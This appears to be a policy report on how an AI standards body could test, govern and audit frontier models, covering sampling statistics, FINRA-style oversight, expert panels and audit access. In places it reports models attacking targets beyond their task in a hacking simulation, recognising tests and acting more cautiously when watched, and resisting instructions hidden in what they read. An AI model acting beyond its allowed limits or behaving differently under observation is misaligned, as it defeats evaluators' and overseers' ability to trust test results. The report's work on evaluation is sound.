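Small samples can easily miss rare behaviour. AISI gave Astra difficult hacking tasks in a simulation and counted how often it attacked targets outside the task. According to OpenAI's card, Astra did so in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. If AISI had stopped after 100 runs with the stricter rules, it would have had about a two-in-three chance of seeing no such attacks.

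### Once or every time

A model that can do something once may not do it reliably. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested both whether models could ever answer questions that most people find easy and how reliably they did so. One question asked how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The Google researchers wrote 136 families of four similar questions, 544 in all, and had 18 models answer each question six times.

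The study considered 16 answers per family of questions, four to each question. It estimated how often a model would get at least one of the 16 right and how often it would get them all right. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, and always got at least one of the 16 right. They got all 16 right for only 85.8% of families on average, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

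Small gaps between models on a single try became large when a model had to be right every time. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single answers and 29.4 points behind on whole families. About half of the models' shortfall came from questions they got wrong on all six tries, and the rest from questions they got right only some of the time. A user can learn to avoid questions that a model always gets wrong, but can't predict when it will fail on the others.

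The study also shows why repeated answers are a poor substitute for more questions. Claude Opus 5.5 gave 3,264 answers and got 91.2% right. If those answers were independent, the margin of error would be about 1 point. Kelly and colleagues report 2.6 points because a model is likely to perform similarly on similar questions and on repeats of the same question.

These figures don't estimate how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed. People aren't perfectly consistent either. One person working alone got 90.8% of the original questions right, and nobody tested whether people could answer a whole family correctly four times.

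For dangerous abilities, a standards body needs to know how likely a model is to succeed at least once in many attempts. If a model has a 5% chance of completing an attack, a criminal who makes 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. For safeguards, which have to work every time, the body needs to know how likely they are to hold against every attempt. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts to redirect it with instructions hidden in material it was reading. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker who made 1,000 of them would have an 88% chance of getting through at least once.

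The body also has to decide how to count refusals. Kelly and colleagues counted a refusal as a failure, which lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score on whole families by 4.4 points. Counting refusals as failures on a test of a dangerous ability would make a model look safer than it is, so evaluators should run ability tests on a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and test refusals separately.

### Models that recognise a test

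Models sometimes recognise that they are in a test, and may then behave differently. Evaluators usually measure this recognition by counting how often a model's written reasoning mentions being tested. OpenAI reports that in Apollo's tests of GPT-6 Astra, the model's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. The rate for the older GPT-5.5 was 27.7% at the high setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

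Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. It describes Claude Mythos 5's rates of awareness as "significant, and not always verbalized", so counting explicit mentions underestimates how often the model is aware of being tested.

The effect on behaviour is harder to measure. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko describes how researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, gave models the same tasks but changed who seemed to be asking. Models answered more cautiously when the person seemed to work for an AI company. The effects were small on average, but the newer models' written reasoning no longer showed that they had recognised the person.

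Whether a model recognises a test matters most when the test measures what the model tends to do. Good behaviour in a recognised test shows that the model knows the rules, but not how it behaves when it doesn't think it is being tested. Bad behaviour also becomes harder to interpret. Astra often considered that AISI's simulation might not be real, and AISI could not tell whether Astra would have attacked real targets. But models from other companies had earlier called parts of a real environment simulated before acting outside their limits, so a model's belief that nothing is real gives little reassurance about how it would act in a real environment.

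In an ability test, a success counts even if the model knew it was being tested. A low score is weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, since it may not have done its best.

Making tests more realistic helps keep models from recognising them. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff's work, and Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of them, far less often than in Apollo's tests. OpenAI's automatic monitor flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra in 34 tasks and by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in 73. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model mentioned being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags than Sol. This is fairly good evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol, though the models may have recognised some of the remaining tasks as tests without saying so.

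The standards body should copy this practice and report results with and without the runs in which a model mentions a test. If half the runs do, the body should treat a clean record as inconclusive. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited AI companies, told Krywko that evaluators need to sample a model when it doesn't think anyone is looking. Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce objected that sampling ordinary use doesn't reveal new problems before they happen. The body can therefore use sampling to check a verdict after release, but it still needs to test models beforehand.

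### Where to put the pass mark

Hassabis proposes that a standards body set the thresholds. Until one does, developers set their own. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for hacking if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems". A model also qualifies if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets. OpenAI decides how many systems count as "many" and which ones count as hardened.

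GPT-6 Astra met this threshold, and OpenAI released it in September with stronger safeguards. So a model that reaches a danger threshold doesn't have to be banned. The body needs to grade separately whether a model's ability calls for special safeguards and whether those safeguards are good enough.

Wherever the body puts a mark, it will make two kinds of mistake. A false alarm delays a safe model, which costs the developer money and deprives customers of something useful, including people who would have used it to repair security flaws. A miss lets a dangerous model through. Suppose a false alarm costs F, a miss costs M, and the evidence gives a probability q that the model is dangerous. Delay has an expected cost of (1 − q)F and release has an expected cost of qM, so delay is better when

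q > F/(F + M)

If delaying a safe model costs $50 million and approving a dangerous one costs $5 billion, the body should delay any model with more than about a 1% chance of being dangerous. Nobody knows these costs precisely, and engineers have no special authority to decide how much risk the public should accept. But the body should publish the costs it assumes, because any pass mark implies some ratio between them.

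Measurement error also affects where the body should set its threshold. Suppose a model is dangerous if it can answer at least 70% of all possible questions of some kind, and the body tests with 100 of them. A model whose true ability is 73% would score below 70% about one time in five. To guard against this, the body could raise the alarm whenever the 95% interval reaches 70%, which happens at a score of about 61%. With 1,000 questions, the threshold could be about 67%. A longer test would therefore cause fewer false alarms about safe models, which gives their developers a reason to help pay for it.

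A false alarm in the short screening tests does little harm because it only leads to full testing. The body can therefore set a low threshold for full testing and require stronger evidence before it blocks a release.

### Whether 30 days is enough

Recent reviews have taken less than the 30 days in Hassabis's plan. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the timetable for one of them. The biosecurity group got access to the model on October 26 and sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later. It received updated versions on November 6 and delivered its final report on November 13. OpenAI released the model on November 17, which was 22 days after SecureBio first got access.

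The review was still useful. SecureBio found that an early version, with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, rarely refused a set of dangerous requests. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all of them. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so the fix strengthened a backup to the filters.

SecureBio had only a week with the updated versions. AISI finished its Zero Energy runs on the day SecureBio reported, so OpenAI had four days to respond to anything either group found. Apollo had three days with the earlier GPT-6 Astra, and gave the limited time as one reason its results were weak evidence.

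Thirty days is enough to run existing tests, fix a simple fault and check the fix, but not to recruit novices for a biology trial, build a new cyber range or investigate unexpected behaviour. The body should therefore start this slower work on earlier versions of the model. If the final version then does noticeably better than those versions on the short tests, the results of the slower work no longer apply.

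The 30 days should be a minimum and begin when the developer hands over the version it intends to release, along with a copy with the safeguards removed. Evaluators could spend the first 20 days on tests and keep the last 10 for repairs and retesting. An unresolved alarm would extend the period.

Developers would find this slow. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days later, so a 30-day review would have taken 40% of the time between them. The body could offer a shorter review for small updates if a quick set of tests shows no large change in ability.

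### A verdict, a graded report or a safety case

Suppose Heron, the start-up's model from the earlier example, tried 300 times to take over a simulated company network and never succeeded. It had 50 million tokens for each attempt, and it was still getting further each time the evaluators raised the limit.

Customers and courts can easily use a single verdict of "pass", but it hides that a larger budget might have changed the result. It also doesn't distinguish a model that barely passed from one that passed by a wide margin, and it gives the developer no reason to exceed the minimum.

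A graded report would give the number of attempts, the 1% upper limit on the success rate, the token budget and the fact that performance was still rising when the test ended. It can also record a change that doesn't cross any threshold. With Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. A pass would not have shown this change. But the labels are vague, and another company might use "low" for a much larger risk, so a standards body would have to define each grade.

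A safety case is a structured written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people. The operator has to make the argument, and a regulator examines it.

For Heron, a test score alone would leave out the arguments that the start-up and a reviewer might make. The start-up might claim that criminals couldn't use the model to take over a defended network at a price they would pay, citing the 300 failed attempts. A reviewer would point to the rising performance. The start-up might then argue that its safeguards would stop such an attack and its staff would notice repeated attempts. That argument would fail if users could download Heron, because they could remove the safeguards and run it unmonitored.

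The weakness of a safety case is that its writers want to reach a particular conclusion. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. An AI developer close to launch would be under similar pressure.

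If passing becomes a condition of release, the body will need to give a yes or no, but it should publish a graded report with every decision. It should ask for a safety case only when a model reaches a danger threshold, since a good one takes a lot of expert time to write and check. It should also pay a separate team to look for the weakest step in the safety case's argument, and publish that team's objections beside the developer's replies, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

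## Who should govern the body, and how should its experts be chosen?

Whoever governs the standards body sets its pass marks, and each pass mark reflects a decision about how much risk the public should accept. The proposals so far would give the job to a government agency, to the industry under an agency's supervision, to the industry alone, or to a board independent of the companies.

| Form | Who appoints its leaders | Who pays | Who can overrule it | What can go wrong |
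|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government agency, such as CAISI | The President or a cabinet secretary | Taxpayers | The White House, Congress and the courts | Politicians can replace its leaders or bury its findings |
| Supervised self-regulator, such as FINRA | Member firms elect some, and the board picks the rest | Member firms | The supervising agency, then the courts | It may go easy on the firms that pay for it |
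| Industry body without supervision | The founding companies | The founding companies | Nobody, except a court in a lawsuit | It can't punish a company that ignores it, and it may write rules that hurt rivals |
| Independent standards board, as in accounting | The trustees of a foundation | Companies, through a levy or the foundation | The regulators that choose whether to adopt its standards | Companies can lobby politicians to lean on it, and it needs others to enforce its rules |

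Hassabis proposed a standards body supervised by government, and the labs are now building one without that supervision. Both plans are modeled on FINRA, but FINRA's power depends on government supervision and compulsory membership.

### How FINRA works

The Maloney Act of 1938 let stockbrokers form associations that regulate their own members under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). One such association, FINRA, took its present form in 2007, when two older regulators merged. By law, nearly every firm that trades securities for the public must join, so a firm that FINRA expels usually has to close.

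Member firms elect seven of FINRA's governors, with separate seats for small, medium and large firms. The board appoints most of the others, including the public governors, who must outnumber those from the industry. The Council on Foreign Relations article warns that "composition drift" can weaken this majority as public members acquire new interests. Because the board appoints the public governors, a board that has become too friendly to the industry can also choose successors who agree with it.

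FINRA charges each firm fees based on its revenue, trading and number of brokers. It keeps the fines it collects, though its policy is to spend them on one-off projects and investor education instead of staff pay.

To change a rule, FINRA files the new text with the SEC, which publishes it for comment. The SEC normally has 45 days to approve it, reject it or start a longer review, which can bring the total to about eight months. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules itself.

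An AI body that renewed its tests every quarter couldn't wait eight months for permission to use each question. But FINRA doesn't have to file guidance that an existing rule fairly implies, and an AI body could work the same way. The supervising agency would approve the list of risks, the danger thresholds and the method of renewing tests, and the body would choose the questions.

When FINRA accuses a firm of breaking the rules, a FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry usually hear the case. The firm can appeal to a council whose members are mostly from outside the industry, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. The penalty can be a reprimand, a fine, a suspension or expulsion.

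### FINRA's record

Critics accuse FINRA of protecting the firms that pay for it. Senator Elizabeth Warren has said so repeatedly, and Kahn cites Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement, who thinks the fines are too low. Bennett said some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay a few million dollars now and then than to follow the rules.

The most specific evidence concerns a power FINRA gained in 2022 to label high-risk firms "restricted". FINRA labelled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting searched public records of customer complaints, regulatory actions and links to brokers from expelled firms, and found at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label.

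SLCG advises law firms that handle securities disputes, so it isn't neutral. Before labelling a firm that meets the numerical criteria, FINRA reviews it and lets it reduce its staff or argue its case, which takes months. Some of the 13 may have avoided the label for good reasons, and others may still have been under review. The finding is a warning sign but doesn't prove favouritism. A regulator that wanted to show its independence would still have explained, for each firm, why it hadn't applied the label.

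FINRA does better on routine inspection. In 2011, the SEC examined about 8% of investment advisers, who have no self-regulator, while the SEC and FINRA together examined about 58% of brokerage firms. Industry fees evidently pay for many inspectors. But these figures don't measure how thorough the examinations were.

FINRA also runs BrokerCheck, a free public database of brokers' disciplinary histories. A 2019 study by Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used it and found that 7% of financial advisers had a record of misconduct. About half of those caught lost their jobs, and 44% of these found another in the industry within a year. So the public record leads many employers to act, but many offenders still stay in the industry.

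A government agency also might not have been stricter. FINRA and its predecessor inspected Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without discovering his fraud. The SEC missed it too, despite receiving six substantial complaints between 1992 and 2008.

More than 3,000 firms share FINRA's costs, an advantage that an AI body would lack. If three labs funded an AI body equally, any one could remove a third of its budget by leaving. The Council on Foreign Relations article recommends multi-year commitments that tie a lab's funding to its promise of access, so that the lab can't quietly withdraw either one. The body should also keep enough in reserve to run for two years after its largest funder leaves.

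### What American law allows

If a model had to pass a private body's tests before anyone could sell it in the United States, that body would be using public power. The Constitution lets a private body help to regulate as long as a public agency makes the final decisions. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of the coal industry set wages and hours for the rest. Four years later it upheld a scheme in which coal producers proposed prices and a government commission could approve, reject or change them.

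Two recent disputes bear on how much control the agency needs. In 2022 a FINRA panel ordered the expulsion of Alpine Securities, a brokerage that had begun charging customers $5,000 a month to keep an account. While Alpine was appealing, FINRA accused it of continuing to break the rules and started a fast-track case to expel it immediately. Alpine sued. In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because the firm might be out of business by the time the SEC ruled.

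The ruling was preliminary and narrow. FINRA could continue its case, and the court did not decide whether FINRA's hearing officers are government officials whom the President must be able to control. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in 2025.

The other dispute concerns horse racing. In 2020 Congress gave a private authority power over the sport's drug and safety rules, under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). An appeals court struck the law down in 2022 because the FTC could not change the authority's rules. Congress gave the FTC that power a few weeks later. The same court then accepted the authority's rule-making but still objected to its power to investigate and punish. Two other appeals courts sided with the authority. In June 2025 the Supreme Court told all three courts to reconsider their rulings, after upholding a private company's role in running a federal telephone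 and internet subsidy because a government commission made the decisions.

A ban on releasing a model resembles an expulsion, since it takes effect immediately and the company may lose its lead over competitors. To be safe, the standards body should recommend the ban and a federal agency should impose it. If evaluators report on day 20 of a 30-day review, the agency would have ten days to decide. It would need its own engineers, because a court might not accept an agency that approves whatever the standards body recommends.

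The government's plan put the SEC in charge of supervision. The FTC supervises the horseracing authority and the futures regulator supervises a self-regulator of its own, so Kahn's claim that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit authority to delegate power to self-regulators is overstated. Each arrangement rests on a law specific to its industry, and no such law covers AI. An executive order could start a voluntary body, but Congress would have to give it FINRA's powers.

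The supervising agency may no longer be independent. For 90 years, Congress could protect the heads of some agencies from being fired over policy. The Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis argues in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026) that the Supreme Court's June decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* means every federal agency except the Federal Reserve now answers to the White House. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) adds a 2024 decision, *Loper Bright*, which ended the courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear law, and predicts that neutral technical oversight by agencies will weaken considerably.

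Under these two lines of cases, a private body needs a federal agency above it to use binding power, but the President can now control that agency. No charter can prevent political interference, but it can make interference visible. The body should publish its technical findings, without dangerous details, before the agency decides, and the agency should have to give written reasons whenever it overrules them. A President could still release a dangerous model or block a safe one, but could not easily pretend that the evaluators had agreed.

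### Five months at the government's testing centre

Political control can affect who leads a testing body. The Trump administration chose Colin Burns to lead CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, then replaced him because he had once worked for Anthropic. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head.

The administration has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally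 to a White House office. By then the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

Nobody gave a reason for Fall's resignation, and some of these reports rely on unnamed officials. The White House has a legitimate interest in learning quickly that a model can attack power stations. But if a testing centre publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether its staff changed a finding to please someone.

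Britain's AI Security Institute has the same legal form and has kept publishing detailed results, including embarrassing details such as its misconfigured router. So a government agency can work well when ministers leave it alone. But the institute also has less power. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) offers to help the industry develop standards and says the institute does not seek to impose requirements. If Parliament let the institute block a release, ministers and companies would have far more reason to influence its findings.

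### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The labs' plan began as a response to Hassabis's July essay, according to CNN reporting cited in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The government was working on its own version at the same time. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop it, and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing it in July. By September, Gadinis was describing a Treasury plan for a body that would report to a Treasury official instead of the SEC.

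The draft executive order stalled, and some of the opposition to a standards body came from the industry. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against one (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google.

Nine days later The Information reported that the three would go ahead without government oversight. They had tentatively named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and were considering several well-known people for chief executive. Stan, in what remains the most recent detailed account, noted on September 28 that the reports did not set out any enforcement powers.

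In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum to work together on safety. According to the Forum's *Our purpose*, the founding companies would set up its charter, funding and executive board, and an advisory board would offer outside views. If the new standards body copies this arrangement, its founders could ignore any advice that would delay a launch.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Someone has to measure results consistently, tell the right people about a failure, and make the company fix it. An authority without legal power could do the first two. It could punish a lab that refused to fix a fault only by publishing the refusal or expelling the lab, and an expelled lab could still sell its models.

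Publishing refusals would be very useful, and an unsupervised body could start within months, while Congress is still debating. The labs could also give it some independence from the first day by letting outsiders choose most of the board and promising not to change the charter without those members' consent. Whether the labs do this will show more about their intentions than whom they choose as chief executive.

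### An independent standards board

Accounting offers a model in which companies pay for the standards but do not write them. According to Gadinis, the profession set up an international committee in London in 1973 that operated as a club for 25 years. The SEC then refused to recognise the committee's rules unless it changed. In 2001 it became a board of mostly full-time members who gave up their jobs at other firms and drew salaries from a separate foundation. Since 2009 a group of public authorities, including the SEC and the European Commission, has been able to veto appointments to the foundation's board of trustees, which chooses the standard-setters. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards.

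America's Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) has a similar design. The SEC treats its standards as authoritative but can override them. Gadinis wants the same for AI, with an independent board writing the standard and auditors checking that each lab has followed it. The auditors' own conflicts of interest are a separate problem.

Even a well-designed board can give way under pressure. In the early 1990s FASB wanted companies to count stock options as an expense, which would have reduced their reported profits. Technology companies lobbied Congress, the Senate voted 88 to 9 against the idea, and FASB settled for disclosure of the cost in a footnote. It required the expense only in 2004, after the Enron scandal. Politicians had no power to appoint FASB's members, but they could threaten to take away its authority.

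Accounting standards also change too slowly to be a model for AI standards. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* that fixed AI standards are actively harmful because they multiply, contradict each other and soon go out of date. They point out that ChatGPT gained new underlying models, image input and image generation in less than a year. In early 2023, a free program called AutoGPT turned text-only models into agents that pursued multi-step plans, a risk no earlier audit had tested for.

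Manheim and colleagues propose a permanent board that keeps revising evaluation methods. It would examine how a company builds a model as well as the finished product, because evaluators can't always detect tampered training data from the model alone. It would also examine the company's safety culture, as aviation inspectors do when they ask employees how seriously managers take safety. Manheim and colleagues want developers, auditors, governments and the public, including people whom AI systems have harmed, to take part continuously.

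The argument for a permanent board is convincing, but the claim that fixed standards do harm is overstated, because the rules governing the tests can stay the same while the questions change.

### How an expert panel would work

Whatever form the body takes, it needs a panel of experts to approve tests and interpret the results. The European Union already has one. Under the AI Act, the European Commission selects scientists with up-to-date expertise who are independent of every AI provider. They may not take instructions from anyone, and their declarations of interests are public. In 2025 the Commission sought up to 60 experts for renewable two-year terms.

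The European panel advises the AI Office on how to evaluate models. If it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can also send the office a "qualified alert". The office may then demand documents from the developer or test the model, but it doesn't have to. The Commission chooses the experts, decides whether to renew their terms, and can disregard their alerts. A stronger design would require a public reply to every alert within, say, 15 days.

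**Selection and terms.** A standards body might have 12 panel members, covering hacking, biology, loss of control, statistics and computer security. Each would serve a single four-year term, with three leaving every year. Because they couldn't be reappointed, members would have no reason to please whoever appoints them. Scientific academies and public-interest groups would draw up a shortlist after an open call, and the board would choose from it but couldn't add names. This avoids what happens at FINRA, where the board finds its own public members.

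Burns's removal shows how hard it is to handle conflicts of interest. A rule against anyone who has worked for a frontier lab would exclude many of the people who best understand frontier models. Genevieve Pham-Kanter's 2014 study of the US drug regulator's advisory committees suggests a more precise rule, aimed at people whose only ties are to the company under review. Members with no financial ties voted in the applicant's favour about 52% of the time, compared with about 63% for members with ties only to the applicant and 84% for members who sat on an advisory board for the applicant alone. Members with ties to several competing companies showed no such bias.

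The study can't prove that money changed anyone's vote, since companies may hire scientists who already like their products, but the difference is large enough to justify excluding anyone who currently earns money from a developer. Ties to several labs would be a poor qualification for an AI panel, because the labs share an interest in light rules. New members should sell all their shares in AI companies and stay out of decisions on a former employer for two years. They should also stay out of decisions on its closest rivals if they still have a financial interest in the outcome, such as a bonus the former employer still owes them. After leaving the panel, they should wait a year before joining a lab.

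A member who has to withdraw from a case (recusal) should leave the room and lose access to the files. The body should publish the recusal and name a substitute from the same field. Without a substitute, a lab could remove the panel's only virologist by offering that person a job.

Experts who discuss a question before voting tend to follow the most senior or confident person. Structured judgement works better. It starts with a precise question, such as whether a trained team using the model will complete a certain test attack within 90 days. Each member privately writes down a probability and their reasons. The members then read each other's reasons with the names removed, discuss them, and make a second private estimate. The panel reports the average and the range.

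Once the answer is known, the body can score each forecast with the Brier score,

(p − o)²

where p is the probability the expert gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose three experts say 10%, 40% and 80%, and the team completes the attack. They score 0.81, 0.36 and 0.04, for an average of 0.40. Their average forecast, 43%, scores 0.32. An average forecast never scores worse than the experts' average score, which is one reason to combine forecasts instead of picking a favourite expert.

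One result shows little about a forecaster's skill, so the panel needs many questions that resolve quickly. It could forecast whether the next model will solve a new cyber range, or how much a score will rise with ten times the tokens. AISI expected Zero Energy to last much longer than it did, and a written forecast would have shown how far off AISI was. The panel shouldn't be scored on whether a model it blocked would have caused a disaster, because nobody will find out.

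Scores are least useful for the rare dangers that matter most. In the earlier example, a body would delay any model with more than about a 1% chance of being dangerous. By the 3/n rule, to show that events they call 1% likely happen no more than 1% of the time, an expert would need about 300 such forecasts in which none of the events happened. No panel member will have such a record in four years. When estimates range from 0.5% to 5%, the panel should publish that range rather than an average that looks precise.

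The panel's job ends with the estimate, and the board should decide how much danger is acceptable.

Any member who disagrees with a decision should be able to publish a signed dissent alongside it. The dissent would show the public that the members did not all agree, and give the agency or a court specific objections to examine. Members might dissent to win attention, but their forecasting records would help readers judge whom to believe.

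Hassabis wants open-source developers on the board, and the Council on Foreign Relations article proposes reserving seats for public-interest groups and allied governments. These members should sit on the board, not the technical panel, because their job is to represent particular groups. The EU similarly separates its scientists from an advisory forum where members from industry, start-ups, universities and civil society speak openly for their interests.

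A seat for "open source" needs a careful definition. Meta and Nvidia have both released models that anyone can download, so either could claim the seat, but their interests differ from those of a university group or of volunteers who maintain a free testing tool. The body could follow FINRA, which holds separate elections for small firms, and let only developers below a certain revenue vote for the open-source seat. Public members mainly need money. A consumer group can't read hundreds of pages of test results unpaid, so the body should pay for the public members' time and for a few technical staff who work only for them.

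### Whether the body would entrench large companies

Cohere's complaint about a "cartel" has some support in the history of standards. In 1980 an American fire-safety association was about to allow plastic pipes for electrical wiring in its model code, which many local governments turn into law. Makers of steel pipes recruited 230 people to join the association and vote at its annual meeting. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. A maker of plastic pipes sued, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the steel companies could face an antitrust claim because the association was private.

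AI developers could easily use a safety standard to exclude competitors. For example, the standard might require a developer to be able to switch off dangerous uses after release. This is a reasonable safety measure, but it would also exclude every model that users can download. That would favor the labs behind the planned authority, which earn most of their AI revenue from closed models. A panel without developers' employees could at least ask whether another safeguard would work as well.

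Hassabis replies that smaller developers are exempt. This answers most of the complaint, because the great majority of start-ups build products on other companies' models or train models far below the frontier, and so would never have to submit anything.

The exemption doesn't help a small company that is catching up with the leaders. If a full review cost $5 million in staff time and fees, Heron's maker would spend more than 5% of its $90 million revenue on it, while a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05%. An exempt company may also lose business if hospitals and banks start asking for a certificate that only frontier models can get.

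Other industries offer some evidence that fixed compliance costs favour large firms. After Europe's data-protection law took effect in 2018, websites used about 15% fewer outside technology suppliers, and Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that small suppliers lost the most while Google's share grew. The number of firms under FINRA fell from about 5,000 in 2007 to about 3,300 in 2023. This is weaker evidence, because a financial crisis and electronic trading also drove small brokers out of business.

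The criticism is therefore largely wrong about ordinary start-ups but largely right about challengers near the frontier. The body can solve most of the cost problem by charging fees in proportion to revenue and running the tests itself, so that Heron's maker pays little for the same review. It should also let exempt developers volunteer for a short, cheap test that earns them a certificate to show customers.

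Fees won't stop the founders from writing rules that suit their own products. Before adopting a standard, the body should publish an estimate of what compliance would cost a small developer and which kinds of model the standard would exclude. Competition authorities should be able to object during the comment period, before companies spend money on compliance.

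## Who should audit developers, with what access, and who should pay?

An audit checks whether a company's claims are true and whether it manages its risks well, which a model test alone can't show. According to NTIA's *Financial Assurance*, financial audits review claims that a company's managers have certified, and they cover its internal controls as well as its figures. An audit of an AI developer might check claims that its safety team can stop a release, or that no employee acting alone can copy the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

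*Frontier AI Auditing* explains that a correct test result can still mislead people about the company. The developer may have a riskier model that only its staff use. It may change a filter or add a tool after the test, so customers get a different system from the one evaluators saw. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may carry out the same requests in small steps when it works as an agent. A company with a secure public interface may guard the model's weights poorly, and a thief could then run the model without safeguards.

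Some companies have their own auditors, whom Farley and Lansang (2025) treat separately from third-party auditors. Internal auditors know the company better, but they work for the managers they check. The US aviation regulator had let Boeing employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX on its behalf before two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In an internal survey, 39% of those employees reported undue pressure from management.

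### One audit from start to finish

Suppose Heron's maker has released the model and claims that customers use the version the standards body tested, that two people must approve any copying of the weights, and that the safety lead approved the release.

The audit starts with a contract that lists the claims to be checked, the period covered and the records the auditor may see. The auditor declares any shares in the company or other work for it, and gets the right to publish an unfavourable conclusion. The two sides also agree on criteria before the auditor sees the evidence, so that they don't argue afterwards about what a rule meant. For example, they might specify that the two people who approve a copy must come from different teams.

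To check the first claim, the auditor sends the same prompts to the tested version and the public service and compares the answers statistically. For the second, the auditor reads access logs and hires penetration testers, who try to steal a dummy file stored in the same way as the weights. For the third, the auditor interviews the safety lead and reads messages from the weeks before launch. The messages might show that managers had promised customers a date before the safety lead approved the release, which the signed approval form alone would not show.

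The auditor can't read every log entry. Suppose the company has 50,000 entries and the auditor reads 300 at random. If 3% of entries recorded violations of the two-person rule, the sample would almost certainly include at least one of them. But if one employee had secretly copied the weights once, the sample would have only a 0.6% chance of including that entry. Because random sampling can reveal careless habits but will probably miss a single deliberate act, the auditor should also use software to search every entry for large transfers.

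The company then reads a draft. It can correct factual errors and add evidence, and the auditor records any objections. If the auditor found nine copies with only one approver, for example, the company fixes its software and the auditor tests the fix.

Financial auditors issue four kinds of opinion, which would also suit AI audits. An auditor accepts the claims in an unqualified opinion, accepts them with a stated exception in a qualified opinion, and rejects them in an adverse opinion. An auditor who couldn't get enough evidence issues a disclaimer. Heron's maker would get a qualified opinion because it broke the copying rule for part of the year. If it had refused to show its logs, it should have received a disclaimer or worse.

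The board receives the full report. The public gets a summary of the scope, the conclusion and the auditor's confidence in it. The auditor confirms that the summary is fair. The opinion also lists the changes that would invalidate it, such as a new model or a weaker filter. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes reviewing slow-changing matters such as safety culture once or twice a year, reviewing releases and incidents as they happen, and monitoring the public service automatically.

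### Degrees of access

What an auditor can conclude depends on the access the company gives them. White-box access includes grey-box access, which includes black-box access. Access to company records is separate, and an auditor may have it without seeing the model's weights.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | Answers to the auditor's own prompts | That the model can do something, or that a safeguard fails | Whether better prompting would reveal more |
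| Grey box | Also some of the model's working, such as its written reasoning or the probabilities it gives to possible next words | Whether the model may be underperforming on purpose, or differs from the one on sale | Causes that do not appear in this partial view |
| White box | Also the weights, the design and all the internal activity | Whether the internal activity fits the model's stated reasons, and what further training could bring out | How to interpret much of that activity, which researchers still understand poorly |
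| Company records | Training data, logs, source code, decisions, and special versions such as one that doesn't refuse | Whether the company followed its own rules, and what the model can do without safeguards | Anything the company didn't record or didn't hand over |

Even with full access to the weights, an auditor can't tell from them who approved a release or whether the company has another model. The third claim about Heron depends entirely on records and interviews. A developer that offers deep technical access but keeps its decisions private has withheld some of the most useful evidence.

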